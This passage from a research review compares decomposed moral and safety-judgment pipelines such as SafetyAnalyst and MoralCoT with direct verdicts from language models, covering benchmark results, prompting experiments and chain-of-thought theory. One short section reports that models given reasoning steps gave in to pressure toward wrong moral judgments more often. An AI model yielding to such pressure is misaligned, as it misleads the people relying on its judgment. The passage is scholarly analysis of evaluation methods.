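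Producing one tree with GPT-4o takes almost 3,000 queries and costs $3.20. To make this affordable, Li and colleagues had five large models, including GPT-4o, write trees for about 19,000 requests, which gave 18.5 million labeled features. They then trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model, on these trees, one to write harms and the other to write benefits. This approach, called distillation, reduces the number of queries per tree to two. On 300 held-out requests, the small models' trees gave an F1 score of 88.8, compared with 91.8 for GPT-4o's trees. F1 combines the share of flagged requests that are unsafe with the share of unsafe requests that the system flags, and 100 is perfect.

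The last step adds up the effects:

H = Σ γ × W_action × W_likelihood × W_extent × W_immediacy

The sum covers every effect in the tree. Each W is a weight for one of the effect's labels, and γ discounts effects that are delayed or beneficial. Benefits count as negative, and SafetyAnalyst labels a request unsafe if H is above zero. Li and colleagues fitted all 28 weights to 250 harmful and 250 benign requests from the WildJailbreak dataset. That is about 18 examples per weight, within the range that Dawes thought necessary for fitted weights to beat equal ones.

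For the request "Can you explain how phishing scams work?", the largest harm is social damage to potential victims, which adds 0.21 to the total. Two kinds of financial loss add 0.07 each. The three largest benefits, all from people and businesses learning to recognize scams, subtract 0.13 each. With the smaller effects included, the total is −0.05, so the verdict is narrowly "safe". Someone running a service for vulnerable people could raise the weight on deception and reverse the verdict.

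However, none of the 28 weights depends on the kind of effect, so a death and a lost job count equally if they follow from the same category of action and have the same likelihood, extent and timing. Li and colleagues suggest that a business could raise the weight on financial loss, but that would require adding a weight to the published formula.

The length of the tree also matters, because the formula adds effects without averaging them. Multiplying the average numbers of stakeholders, actions and effects gives about 210 harms for a harmful request and 90 for a benign one. Much of the signal may therefore come from how many harms the model lists. Omitting a harm is still a serious problem. When someone asked for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies, SafetyAnalyst failed to list the physical harm to the babies.

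### Why benefits count for so little

Benefits received 7.59% of the weight of harms, so it takes about 13 benefits to offset one otherwise equal harm. (If this figure is the discount in the formula, no benefit could subtract more than 0.076, so the 0.13 in the phishing example is hard to explain.) When Li and colleagues randomly shuffled the benefit weights, F1 on ordinary requests fell from 90.9 to 89.9. Shuffling the harm weights lowered it to 78.6.

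This low weight is weak evidence of how people trade off harms and benefits. The labels only had to separate harmful requests from benign ones, which a count of serious harms can mostly do. Li and colleagues suspect that the people or models who labeled the requests gave too little thought to the value of a helpful answer.

The task is also much narrower than moral judgment. A request for help wording a white lie to a friend is safe by the standards of these benchmarks, whatever people think of the lie. SafetyAnalyst's results are therefore evidence about adding up considerations only on a question where harm matters more than honesty, loyalty or consent.

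### SafetyAnalyst against direct classifiers

Li and colleagues compared SafetyAnalyst with nine specialized safety systems and with GPT-4. WildGuard, the strongest of the specialized systems, is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on labeled requests to give the verdict directly. The figures are F1 scores, and the last row is the unweighted average of the other rows.

| Test set | Requests | SafetyAnalyst | WildGuard | GPT-4 |
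|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 88.8 | 99.5 | 100 |
| HarmBench | 159 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 100 |
| WildGuardTest, ordinary | 960 | 90.9 | 91.7 | 93.4 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 796 | 79.6 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 84.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 9,450 | 75.4 | 58.2 | 78.2 |
| Average weighted by requests | | 81.2 | 71.7 | 81.6 |
| Plain average | | 86.6 | 87.0 | 89.6 |

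SafetyAnalyst's 9.5-point lead over WildGuard comes almost entirely from SORRY-Bench, which supplies more than half of the requests. WildGuard is ahead on four of the six test sets, and slightly ahead overall if each set counts equally. WildGuard did badly on SORRY-Bench partly because it failed to recognize unsafe requests in Marathi, Malayalam and Tamil. The two systems start from different base models, so this failure may reflect which languages WildGuard's base model knows.

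Only WildGuardTest contains both safe and unsafe requests. On the other sets, which make up 90% of the total, a system that flagged everything would score 100. High scores there show that a system catches unsafe requests, but not that it leaves harmless ones alone. WildGuard scores highest on both parts of WildGuardTest, but the same team built the system and the test set, which may favor it.

GPT-4, with no training on the task, scored slightly higher than SafetyAnalyst on the weighted average and three points higher on the unweighted one. For the two largest sets, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, which was also one of SafetyAnalyst's teachers. Those results provide the comparison that was missing for Kaleido, between a model and its teacher's direct verdicts. SafetyAnalyst scored 4.4 points higher than GPT-4o on AIR-Bench and 2.8 points lower on SORRY-Bench, so splitting the judgment made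 no consistent difference. Much of GPT-4o's advantage on SORRY-Bench comes from requests written in simple ciphers, which it could decode and SafetyAnalyst could not.

SafetyAnalyst also takes about 28 times as long as WildGuard on the same hardware, at 6.12 seconds per request compared with 0.22. Running its harm and benefit models in parallel would halve its time. Li and colleagues recommend the system where people need to inspect or adjust decisions, which is a better reason to use it than its accuracy.

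### The same labels for both designs

Later research on safety classifiers includes the control that COMETH lacks. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same labeled data in several ways. One version gave the label directly, and another wrote out its reasoning first. A larger model, shown the correct labels, wrote the reasoning examples for training. The tests covered standard safety benchmarks and custom policies, such as a ban on financial advice. The figures are average F1 scores on a 100-point scale.

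| Training | Safety benchmarks | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| Labels only | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Labels and full reasoning | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Labels and one sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Half with reasoning, half without, tested without | 84.7 | 85.5 |

A comparison like COMETH's, between the reasoning model and the untrained one, would show a gain of 6.7 points on the safety benchmarks. Training on labels alone accounts for 5.8 of those points, and reasoning adds the other 0.9. On custom policies, reasoning adds 3.3 of the 9.0 points gained. This fits the prediction that intermediate steps help more when the test differs from the training data.

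The last row shows that a model can benefit from training on reasoning examples even if it doesn't write any reasoning when it answers. On the safety benchmarks, this version did at least as well as the one that reasoned every time. Koh and colleagues found something similar with concept labels for x-rays. But the reasoning here is free text that doesn't determine the verdict, so the experiment doesn't directly test weighted scores.

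The closest test of those is *PluriHarms* (2026), led by the same researcher as SafetyAnalyst. Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100. Many requests were borderline, such as a question about which objects people use most often to harm themselves. They refitted SafetyAnalyst's weights to the ratings of 100 requests and tested the refitted system on the other 50. They gave competing models the same 100 requests and ratings as examples in the prompt. The figures are average errors on a scale where 1 is the full range, so lower is better.

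| System | Given average ratings | Given each person's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnalyst, refitted | 0.361 | 0.311 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.273 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.261 | 0.209 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.254 | 0.196 |

Direct prediction is much more accurate when it uses the same labels. This is true even with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, so model size doesn't explain the difference, although Qwen3 returned usable answers only 88% of the time. GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.263 without any examples, so the average ratings barely reduced its error.

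SafetyAnalyst's error is close to the 0.386 that random answers produce. If the random answers were spread evenly over the scale, always answering 50 would give an error between 0.27 and 0.37. SafetyAnalyst may therefore be no better than a constant answer on this task, whereas GPT-4.1's error is below that whole range.

The problem may lie more in the formula than in the considerations. Li and colleagues designed the sum to separate safe requests from unsafe ones, and a sum of hundreds of effects easily becomes extreme, so it fits ratings of borderline cases poorly. In another analysis of the same data, they used regression to predict ratings from readable features, including SafetyAnalyst's actions and effects and the values that Kaleido listed. Forty-two of these features explained 27% of the variation in ratings, compared with 34% for the same number of unreadable features extracted from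 Qwen3 4B's internal activity. Both figures appear to describe the fit to the full set of requests, so they may be too high, but the gap between them is modest. The readable features evidently contain much of the relevant information, and a more flexible formula might use it better.

### Moving the weights to new labels

SafetyAnalyst's weights carried over well from WildJailbreak to other safety benchmarks, with an F1 of 90.9 on the ordinary requests in WildGuardTest. The labels in all of these datasets mark what an AI should refuse. On *PluriHarms*, where ordinary people rated borderline requests on a scale, SafetyAnalyst did not transfer well even with new weights. How well a fitted pipeline transfers may therefore depend on whether the new labels measure the same thing as the old ones.

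COMETH has no comparable test. Its features for theft, such as "fruit from stall", are no help in judging a lie, so it needs new human judgments, clusters and features for each new kind of act. Kaleido can score an unfamiliar act immediately because its values, such as honesty and fairness, apply to almost anything.

Learned weights may be most useful for capturing differences between people. Fitting SafetyAnalyst's 28 weights to each rater separately, instead of to the average, reduced its error from 0.361 to 0.311. But giving GPT-4.1 each rater's own examples reduced its error slightly more, from 0.254 to 0.196, without explicit weights.

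## Prompting experiments that keep the model fixed

Giving one model two prompts is the simplest way to hold training and size constant. A researcher asks the model for a verdict on an act, then asks it to work through some steps before judging the same act. COMETH's comparison also used the same language models on both sides, but its pipeline had learned from human labels that the direct prompts lacked. An experiment that changes only the prompt removes that advantage, provided neither prompt includes labeled examples.

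The two prompts still differ in several ways. Suppose one tells the model to name the values at stake in a lie before judging it. That instruction supplies moral content by pointing the model toward values. It also makes the model write more, and it changes the wording of the request, which can affect the answer by itself.

A free-reasoning prompt, which tells the model to explain its thinking before it answers but not what to consider, is a useful control. If prescribed moral steps do no better than free reasoning, their moral content probably adds little. If they do better, the content may be the cause, but so may the prompt's length or wording. Testing the wording requires another control. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses one that moves, reorders or removes the instructions without adding moral evidence.

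In all of these experiments the verdict is free, because the model writes it itself.

### MoralCoT and permissible rule-breaking

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind in *When to Make Exceptions*. They collected 148 short cases in which someone breaks a rule, along with people's judgments of whether that was acceptable. In 66 cases someone cuts in line, in 54 someone damages a neighbor's property, and in 28 a child at a summer camp jumps into the pool "cannonball" style, which the camp has banned.

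The line-cutting cases build on *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), which asked people about cutting in line in everyday settings. The researchers varied the details systematically, and small changes can reverse the verdict. Of 86 people, 88% would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order without waiting. Only 5% would let someone skip ahead because their flight leaves in three hours. The camp cases test a rule that Jin and colleagues invented, which is unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data.

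Their prompting method, MoralCoT, follows a theory of how people handle such cases. According to this theory, people consider what a rule is for, whether breaking it in this case would defeat that purpose, and what else is at stake. MoralCoT turns this into six questions:

- Does the action violate a rule?
- What is the reason for the rule?
- Who is affected?
- Who will be worse off, and by how much?
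- Who will be better off, and by how much?
- Do the benefits of breaking the rule outweigh the costs?

A seventh question asks for the verdict, yes or no. The model answers the questions one at a time, and each answer becomes part of the next prompt. If t is the case, qᵢ is a question and aᵢ is the model's answer, then

aᵢ = f(t, q₁, a₁, …, qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁, qᵢ)

where f is the model. The model here was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Jin and colleagues compared MoralCoT with a direct question to InstructGPT, with Delphi, and with Delphi++, a version of Delphi trained on about 200,000 more situations from the public demo. The accuracy and F1 figures for the two InstructGPT methods are averages over four wordings of the prompt. The last two columns are estimates that follow from the published accuracies and error types.

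| System | Accuracy | F1 | Acceptable cases approved (of 58) | Unacceptable cases approved (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 60.8 | 46.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delphi | 61.3 | 48.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Delphi++ | 62.2 | 58.3 | 15 | 13 |
| InstructGPT, asked directly | 64.4 | 53.9 | 6 | 1 |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 66.1 | 64.5 | 24 | 17 |

MoralCoT's F1 is 10.5 points higher than direct prompting's, but its accuracy is only 1.7 points higher, which is two or three cases out of 148. With direct prompting, InstructGPT answered "no" in almost every case. With MoralCoT's six questions, it answered "yes" in about 18 more of the acceptable cases and about 16 more of the unacceptable ones, so the new correct answers and new mistakes nearly cancel out in accuracy. F1 rises more because it averages the scores for the "yes" and "no" classes, weighted by how common each is, and direct prompting had a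 low "yes" score because it found so few of the exceptions.

With so few cases, the sampling error on each accuracy figure is about four points, and MoralCoT's accuracy also varied by about four points between wordings. The results are good evidence that the questions made InstructGPT allow exceptions more often, but weak evidence that it became better at identifying which exceptions people allow. Most of the improvement in F1 also comes from one rule, cutting in line, where F1 rose from 42.4 to 62.1. It rose from 50.5 to 54.0 on cannonballing and from 70.0 to 70.7 on property damage, where always answering "no" scores 70.6.

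The steps did not help InstructGPT predict how people split, either. Jin and colleagues used cross-entropy (lower is better) to compare the probability it gave to "yes" with the share of people who had said yes. It scored 1.59 with direct prompting and 3.20 with MoralCoT, both worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every case a 50% chance. Since accuracy barely changed, writing out the steps probably pushed the model's probabilities closer to 0 or 1, including when its answers were wrong.

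### Why the questions may have helped

When Jin and colleagues prompted InstructGPT to explain its direct verdicts, the explanation cited the literal rule without mentioning the new circumstances in 79% of cases. In one case, a camp bans cannonballs to keep splashes off the children's art, but rain has already ruined the art. Most people accepted a child's cannonball, while InstructGPT rejected it on the grounds that the child was still breaking the rule. Asking about the reason for the rule seems well suited to correcting that mistake.

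However, InstructGPT was poor at the reasoning the questions were meant to prompt. Jin and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the same cases and compared its answers with people's. It was right 54% of the time about how much harm an act would do, compared with 29% for random answers, and 50% of the time about the benefit, compared with 24%. On whether the act respected the purpose of the rule, it was right 40% of the time, barely above the 37% for random answers. The theory behind MoralCoT depends most on purpose, so the gain in F1 probably doesn't come from correctly identifying each rule's purpose.

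A simpler possibility is that the shift from "no" to "yes" comes partly from the wording of the final question. Three of the four direct prompts ask whether it is acceptable to "break the rule", which labels the act a violation. Three of MoralCoT's four final questions ask only whether the action was OK or acceptable. Comparing only the versions that end with the same question would test this with the data Jin and colleagues already collected.

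The sixth question also comes close to asking for the verdict, because a model that has just written that the benefits outweigh the costs has little left to decide. MoralCoT may therefore be asking the model to judge costs and benefits instead of rules. The natural comparison would be a single direct question about costs and benefits.

The experiment has no control prompt that only tells the model to think step by step before answering, so it can't show whether these six questions work better than that instruction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, interprets MoralCoT more favorably, as a case where a prompt that follows the structure of human reasoning narrows the gap between the model and people. It infers that human reasoning has a structure the model did not use unprompted. Testing that inference requires the missing control, because any prompt that made InstructGPT apply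 the rule less literally might have narrowed the gap as much.

### Free reasoning against prescribed steps

The later paper *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) tests that control on the same 148 cases. It gave four kinds of prompt to 12 open models with 3 billion to 123 billion parameters.

- Label only: the model gives its answer directly.
- Free reasoning: the model explains its thinking in its own way, then answers.
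- Value scaffold: the model considers the case through the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as benevolence, security and tradition, and then through care ethics, which emphasizes empathy and relationships.
- First principles: the model breaks the case into basic facts, relates them to the values involved and reasons from there to a conclusion.

None of the prompts includes labeled examples. The headline result comes from a regression on the models' accuracies:

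accuracy = constant + model effect + dataset effect + prompt effect + error

The model effect accounts for some models being better than others on every dataset, and the dataset effect for some datasets being harder for every model. The prompt effect is the remaining difference from the label-only prompt. Chakraborty and colleagues report gains of 3.6 points for free reasoning, 3.7 for the value scaffold and 7.3 for first principles.

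Every model received every prompt on every dataset, so the effect of changing the prompt should equal the simple difference in average accuracy. The table below shows the average of the 12 models' published accuracies, with the number of test cases in parentheses.

| Dataset | Label only | Free reasoning | Value scaffold | First principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope (18,387) | 68.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
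| UniMoral (582) | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Rule-breaking cases (148) | 58.3 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
| ETHICS, deontology (3,536) | 59.1 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 67.7 |
| Average | 62.4 | 65.8 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The differences in this table are 3.4, 3.7 and 7.1 points, which differ slightly from the regression's figures for unclear reasons. In both sets of figures, the value scaffold is only 0.1 to 0.3 points better than free reasoning, so a prompt that doesn't mention values achieves nearly all of the scaffold's advantage over the label-only prompt.

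The small average combines gains and losses. The scaffold beats free reasoning by 1.5 points on the rule-breaking cases and 1.4 on UniMoral, but trails it by 2.1 points on ETHICS. Eight of the 12 models did worse on ETHICS with the scaffold than with free reasoning, and four of them did worse than with no reasoning. The deontology questions in ETHICS are about whether a particular excuse or duty is reasonable, and surveying ten general values may distract the models from that.

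First-principles reasoning, by contrast, beats free reasoning by 1.4 to 5.6 points on all four datasets, so how a model is told to reason can affect its performance.

### What the first-principles result supports

In the examples that Chakraborty and colleagues print, a model following the first-principles prompt lists the facts, states which values conflict, and names the considerations that count most and least before it answers. This is closer to weighing considerations than the value scaffold is, because the scaffold supplies a stock list, while the first-principles prompt makes the model find and rank what is at stake in the particular case. The result could mean that identifying specific considerations helps, or that any orderly set of steps would help.

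A preliminary test gives the second idea some support. Chakraborty and colleagues tried six reasoning strategies on two of the models and report that a step-by-step prompt and a prompt about the people affected performed comparably to first principles. Running the plain step-by-step prompt on all 12 models would have been a stronger control than free reasoning, because that prompt, like the first-principles one, prescribes a form for the reasoning.

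The preliminary test may also have led to an overstated advantage for the value scaffold. The researchers used the same two models, Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo, to choose the scaffold from 32 combinations of four value systems and eight ethical theories, and they tested these on the same four datasets as the final comparison. The winner of many trials tends to look better than it is because its score is partly luck, and free reasoning didn't go through such a selection.

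Without the two models used for selection, the published accuracies give average gains over the label-only prompt of 3.3 points for free reasoning, 3.7 for the scaffold and 7.0 for first principles, almost the same as with all 12 models. The choice therefore doesn't seem to have been tailored to those two models. It could still have been tailored to the datasets, and only tests on new datasets could rule that out.

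The winning scaffold averaged 62.7% on the two selection models but 65.8% in the final tables, for the same prompt type, models and datasets. Something about the prompts or the runs apparently changed between the two stages, and the unexplained three-point difference is almost as large as the effects under study.

Among these models, the gain from first principles doesn't depend much on size. It averages 7.4 points for the five small models, 7.0 for the four medium ones and 6.6 for the three large ones. Chakraborty and colleagues' regression accounts for over 92% of the variation in accuracy, which they take as confirmation that prompt structure is central. But the regression also includes the model and the dataset, and in the published tables the choice of dataset alone accounts for more than twice as much variation as the choice of prompt.

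### Length, labels and a leaky baseline

Chakraborty and colleagues capped every output at 2,048 tokens (word fragments), but outputs could still differ in length. The prompts with several steps presumably produced more text than free reasoning, which produced more than a bare label. Their comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the steps' content from the effect of their length. That would require a length-matched control.

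The label-only prompt did not reliably prevent reasoning. In several printed examples, the answer to that prompt is a short paragraph that mentions the person's values and weighs the options. If this was common, the gap between direct answers and free reasoning would be larger with a baseline that allowed only a label, but the gap between free reasoning and the prescribed steps would not change.

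The four datasets also measure different things. Value Kaleidoscope, which takes its labels from the same GPT-4 dataset that Kaleido was trained on, tests valence rather than the verdict. The UniMoral examples describe an annotator, and the model has to match that annotator's own choice. Only the rule-breaking cases compare an overall verdict with the majority view of a large group, and there are just 148 of them. The regression nevertheless gives each dataset equal weight.

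On those cases, nine of the 12 models did worse with the label-only prompt than a system that always answers "no". With the first-principles prompt, all 12 did better than that system, and the best, Mistral Large, reached 74.3%. A general instruction to reason accounted for 3.3 of the 8.9 points that the first-principles prompt added, or a little over a third. Jin and colleagues had no such control on these cases. The first-principles steps differ from MoralCoT's six questions, so the share for MoralCoT could be different. Today's best models are much stronger than any of the 12, and they may need less help to look beyond the literal rule.

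### When the steps lower accuracy

The same kinds of prompt gave mixed results on newer models. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) adapted the value scaffold and the first-principles prompt and compared them with eight other prompting methods on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. One test used short ETHICS scenarios that are either acceptable or unacceptable. Another used Scruples, a collection of personal dilemmas from Reddit. For each dilemma, the model has to say whether the author, the other party, everybody or nobody is at fault, or whether more information is needed.

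The figures below are averages over the four models. The token counts appear to include the prompt as well as the answer.

| Prompt | ETHICS accuracy | Tokens | Scruples accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 92.2 | 179 | 47.3 | 657 |
| "Think step by step" | 91.5 | 228 | 46.8 | 710 |
| Value scaffold | 88.3 | 1,354 | 52.7 | 1,968 |
| First principles | 90.3 | 560 | 54.6 | 1,531 |
| Role | 91.8 | 259 | 55.7 | 860 |
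| Five labeled examples with brief reasons | 92.7 | 563 | 58.9 | 937 |

On ETHICS, both kinds of prescribed steps reduced accuracy for all four models. The value scaffold lowered it by almost four points on average and used more than seven times as many tokens as the direct prompt. These scenarios are short and were written to have clear answers, so a direct reading is usually enough. Extra steps have few mistakes to correct and can introduce new ones, as happened when Delphi-Hybrid reconsidered ordinary queries from the Norm Bank.

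On Scruples, the scaffold added 5.4 points and first-principles prompting added 7.3. The stories are longer, several people may share the blame, and there are five possible answers, so a structured prompt has more to organize. Plain step-by-step prompting made almost no difference on average, which suggests that these gains require more than a general instruction to reason. First-principles prompting raised Gemini's accuracy from 34.8% to 49.3% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 50.3% to 47.0%.

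The role prompt tells the model that it is an ethics professor and asks for a concise answer, with no instruction to list values or facts. It did slightly better on Scruples than the first-principles prompt, with a little over half the tokens. A change in wording can therefore produce as large a gain as a sequence of moral steps. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Thomas and colleagues used labeled development cases to choose the sentence in which each model acknowledged its role. The prompt with five examples also used labels, from the same dataset as the test.

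The templates name a single value, conformity, for the model to consider in every case. When Thomas and colleagues replaced it with self-direction, Claude's accuracy on Scruples with the value scaffold fell from 60.7% to 54.1%. Its accuracy with the direct prompt was 54.6%, so changing one value erased the whole gain. With first principles, the same change lowered accuracy by 2.3 points and left most of the gain in place. Reddit users judge strangers by shared expectations about behavior, and conformity may suit that task better than self-direction does. If so, the scaffold improved accuracy on Scruples by pointing Claude toward the annotators' standard, and it could lower accuracy where annotators care about something else.

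This result differs from that of the 12-model study, where naming values made little difference overall. The two are compatible because a list of all ten values gives a model little guidance about which ones matter to the annotators, whereas a single value can push verdicts in a particular direction. That shift helps or hurts depending on whose labels the researchers use.

The two longest methods did worst. In Thought Experiment, the model poses counterfactual questions about the case, answers them, writes three summaries, picks one and then gives its verdict. Average accuracy fell to 82.3% on ETHICS, with about 14,000 tokens per case, and to 28.9% on Scruples, with about 17,000. Self-Correct, in which the model criticizes its own answer and revises it up to three times, averaged 78.8% on ETHICS and 41.7% on Scruples. Both methods were tested on smaller samples than the simpler prompts. Some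 of the loss may also come from formatting, as with Llama's unusable answers in the COMETH comparison, because a program had to extract the label from long free-form answers.

"Direct" prompting is also harder to define with newer models, because many can reason before they answer without being told to. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five recent models with this reasoning turned off and on. It found that the models agreed with each other about equally often either way, except on a small group of disputed scenarios.

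### More willing or more accurate

MoralCoT moved InstructGPT toward "yes" on acceptable and unacceptable cases alike. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) later found the same pattern with plain chain of thought. It measures how often nine models go along with pressure toward a wrong moral judgment and toward a right one. Writing out some reasoning first raised the average rate from 37.1% to 50.7% for pressure toward the wrong judgment and from 36.8% to 51.0% for pressure toward the right one, so the models changed their answers more often but were no better at telling when they should.

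Accuracy can hide such a shift or make it look like better judgment. If most labels in a test are "yes", a prompt that makes the model say "yes" more often will raise accuracy even if the model gets no better at telling cases apart. Researchers can check for this by reporting errors in both directions, as Jin and colleagues did. An even better comparison would adjust the cutoff on the direct prompt's probabilities so that it approves the same share of acts as the other prompt. Any advantage the other prompt still had would then have to come from sorting acts better.

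### Asking one model for the parts and the whole

The prompts described so far produce considerations in words, and none converts them into numbers that determine the verdict. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) comes closer to that design. The same model judges single acts and people described by two acts, and the researchers express both sets of judgments as Elo scores, the kind of rating used to rank chess players. The sum of the two acts' scores explains 73% of the variation in the scores for the pairs. The match is imperfect because the model gives extra weight to the more extreme act. The researchers compare the sum with the model's own verdicts, so the result doesn't show whether the sum or the direct judgment is closer to what people think.

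Another experiment tests only the first step of a decomposed pipeline, listing the considerations. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. They compared the models' ordinary written analyses with lists of criteria the same models wrote when given the philosophers' task. The figures are the percentages of the philosophers' points covered, weighted by importance, on 100 dilemmas.

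| Model | Ordinary analysis | List of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

When asked to list considerations, a model includes some that it leaves out of its ordinary answer. This is the best evidence from a fixed model that a separate listing step is useful, because a pipeline can't weigh a consideration missing from its list. The improvement is largest for the small models, which also fits the idea that direct prompting leaves some of their knowledge unused.

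Part of the improvement may come only from the format. A list can mention many points without connecting them, so it has more chances to match the philosophers' points than an essay that argues for a conclusion. The scores also come from another language model, which may too readily count short, general criteria as matches. An 8-billion-parameter Llama covers nearly as many points as GPT-5.4, which suggests either that listing considerations is easy or that the measure can't distinguish a good list from a mediocre one.

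Zhu and Lazar distinguish the ability to identify considerations from the ability to weigh them, and they did not measure verdict accuracy. A direct test of both abilities would have the model give a verdict on each of the 148 rule-breaking cases, then separately rate the relevance and valence of each consideration. A fixed formula would add up these ratings to produce a second verdict, which would therefore be bound to them. Both verdicts would use the same model, cases and human labels.

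## Whether extra computation alone explains the gains

Comparing a model's direct verdict with a sum of its own scores would hold training and size constant, but the two verdicts would still take different amounts of computation. A decomposed pipeline can use extra computation to produce longer outputs, as MoralCoT does with its six questions, to call the model more times, or to generate candidates that it mostly discards, such as the 100 that Kaleido generates for each act. Any of these might improve the verdict even if the considerations contributed nothing.

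### What a written step adds

These language models are transformers, which pass each token of text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a token can take in information from the tokens before it. A model that has to answer immediately must reach its verdict within that fixed number of layers. If it writes something first, it takes each written token back in as input and passes it through the layers, and later tokens can use the results. Writing 200 tokens about honesty and kindness therefore gives the model 200 more passes through the layers before it answers.

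Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much this can add, under some assumptions about the network's design. If n is the length of the input and t(n) is the number of tokens written before the answer, then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens. It includes every problem that a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, can solve in t(n) steps. A Turing machine can solve every problem in the set with memory proportional to t(n) + log n.

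| Written tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more at most |
| About n | Anything that requires tracking a fixed set of states through the input |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For a 100-token description, log n is about seven tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that so few tokens would help solve. A list of eight scored considerations runs to a few hundred tokens, which is enough for the theory to allow a real gain. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes a similar result for networks that store numbers at limited precision, where written steps let a network of fixed depth solve serial problems that would otherwise need ever more layers.

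Moral descriptions can contain serial problems, in which each step needs the result of the step before. Suppose Ana lends her bike and then keeps changing her mind, and the story includes each reversal but not whether she is currently lending it. Taking the bike is acceptable only if the number of reversals is even, and a model can keep track by writing down whether the loan stands after each one.

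Few everyday cases look like that. Kaleido scores each consideration separately, so a network could compute all eight scores in parallel, and adding up a list of numbers is within TC⁰. The theory therefore gives no reason to think that a weighted sum needs written steps. It also describes networks with ideal parameters on inputs of growing length, so it can't predict whether a trained model will judge a lie described in two sentences better after writing about it.

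### Computation without content

Researchers can separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of written reasoning by placing meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. These tokens let the network do more computation before it answers, but they contain no reasoning.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that filler, such as a row of dots, can replace written steps on some problems. They trained a transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters on 3SUM, a task in which the model receives a list of multi-digit items and must decide whether any three have digits that sum to a multiple of ten in every position. With 12 items, the model was right 66% of the time without filler, close to guessing, even after five times as much training. With dots, it was right every time. On a simpler pair-matching task,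 accuracy was 78.7% with no intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps, so filler gave about 90% of the improvement that written steps did.

Filler dots help a model solve 3SUM because the problem splits into independent parts. Each dot can hold the sum of one pair, and the next layer can check every pair against the remaining items at once. Scoring considerations separately and adding up the scores can be split in the same way, so in principle a model could do it over a row of dots.

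Pfau and colleagues found it hard to teach a model to use filler dots. Training on dots alone left accuracy at about 71%, no better than without filler. The model learned to use the dots only when half its training examples showed written solutions that split the problem into parallel parts. When later steps in the written solutions depended on earlier results, the model failed to use the dots in nearly all training runs. People usually write moral arguments in this serial way.

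Filler also can't replace written steps on serial problems. A transformer with a polynomial number of filler tokens is still limited to TC⁰, because it never reads back a result it has written. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a stronger limit for a simplified transformer in which each attention unit reads a single position. This transformer can tell whether a count is odd or even, as with Ana's reversals, using a number of written steps proportional to the input length. With filler instead, the number of tokens would have to grow faster than any polynomial in that length.

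Commercial models of 2023, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on standard tests. Larger recent models do benefit from it, without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, open models with 671 billion and one trillion parameters. On chains of equations, filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek and from 18% to 36% for Kimi. The gains were smaller when the model had to recall facts. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 61% to 70% when it had to work out a place name and give its last letter, and from 21% to 24% when it had to add two recalled numbers. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained slightly on the letter task and not at all on the addition task.

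Two controls make it unlikely that the models were merely responding to a longer prompt. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense because a token can't read text that comes after it. Performance plateaued about 10 points lower with scrambled counting or alphabet sequences than with ordered ones. Brauer and colleagues also copied the network's stored state for the filler positions from one question into another. In the addition task, this moved the first question's answer from 96th to 11th place among the second question's candidate answers, so the filler positions held information that the final answer used.

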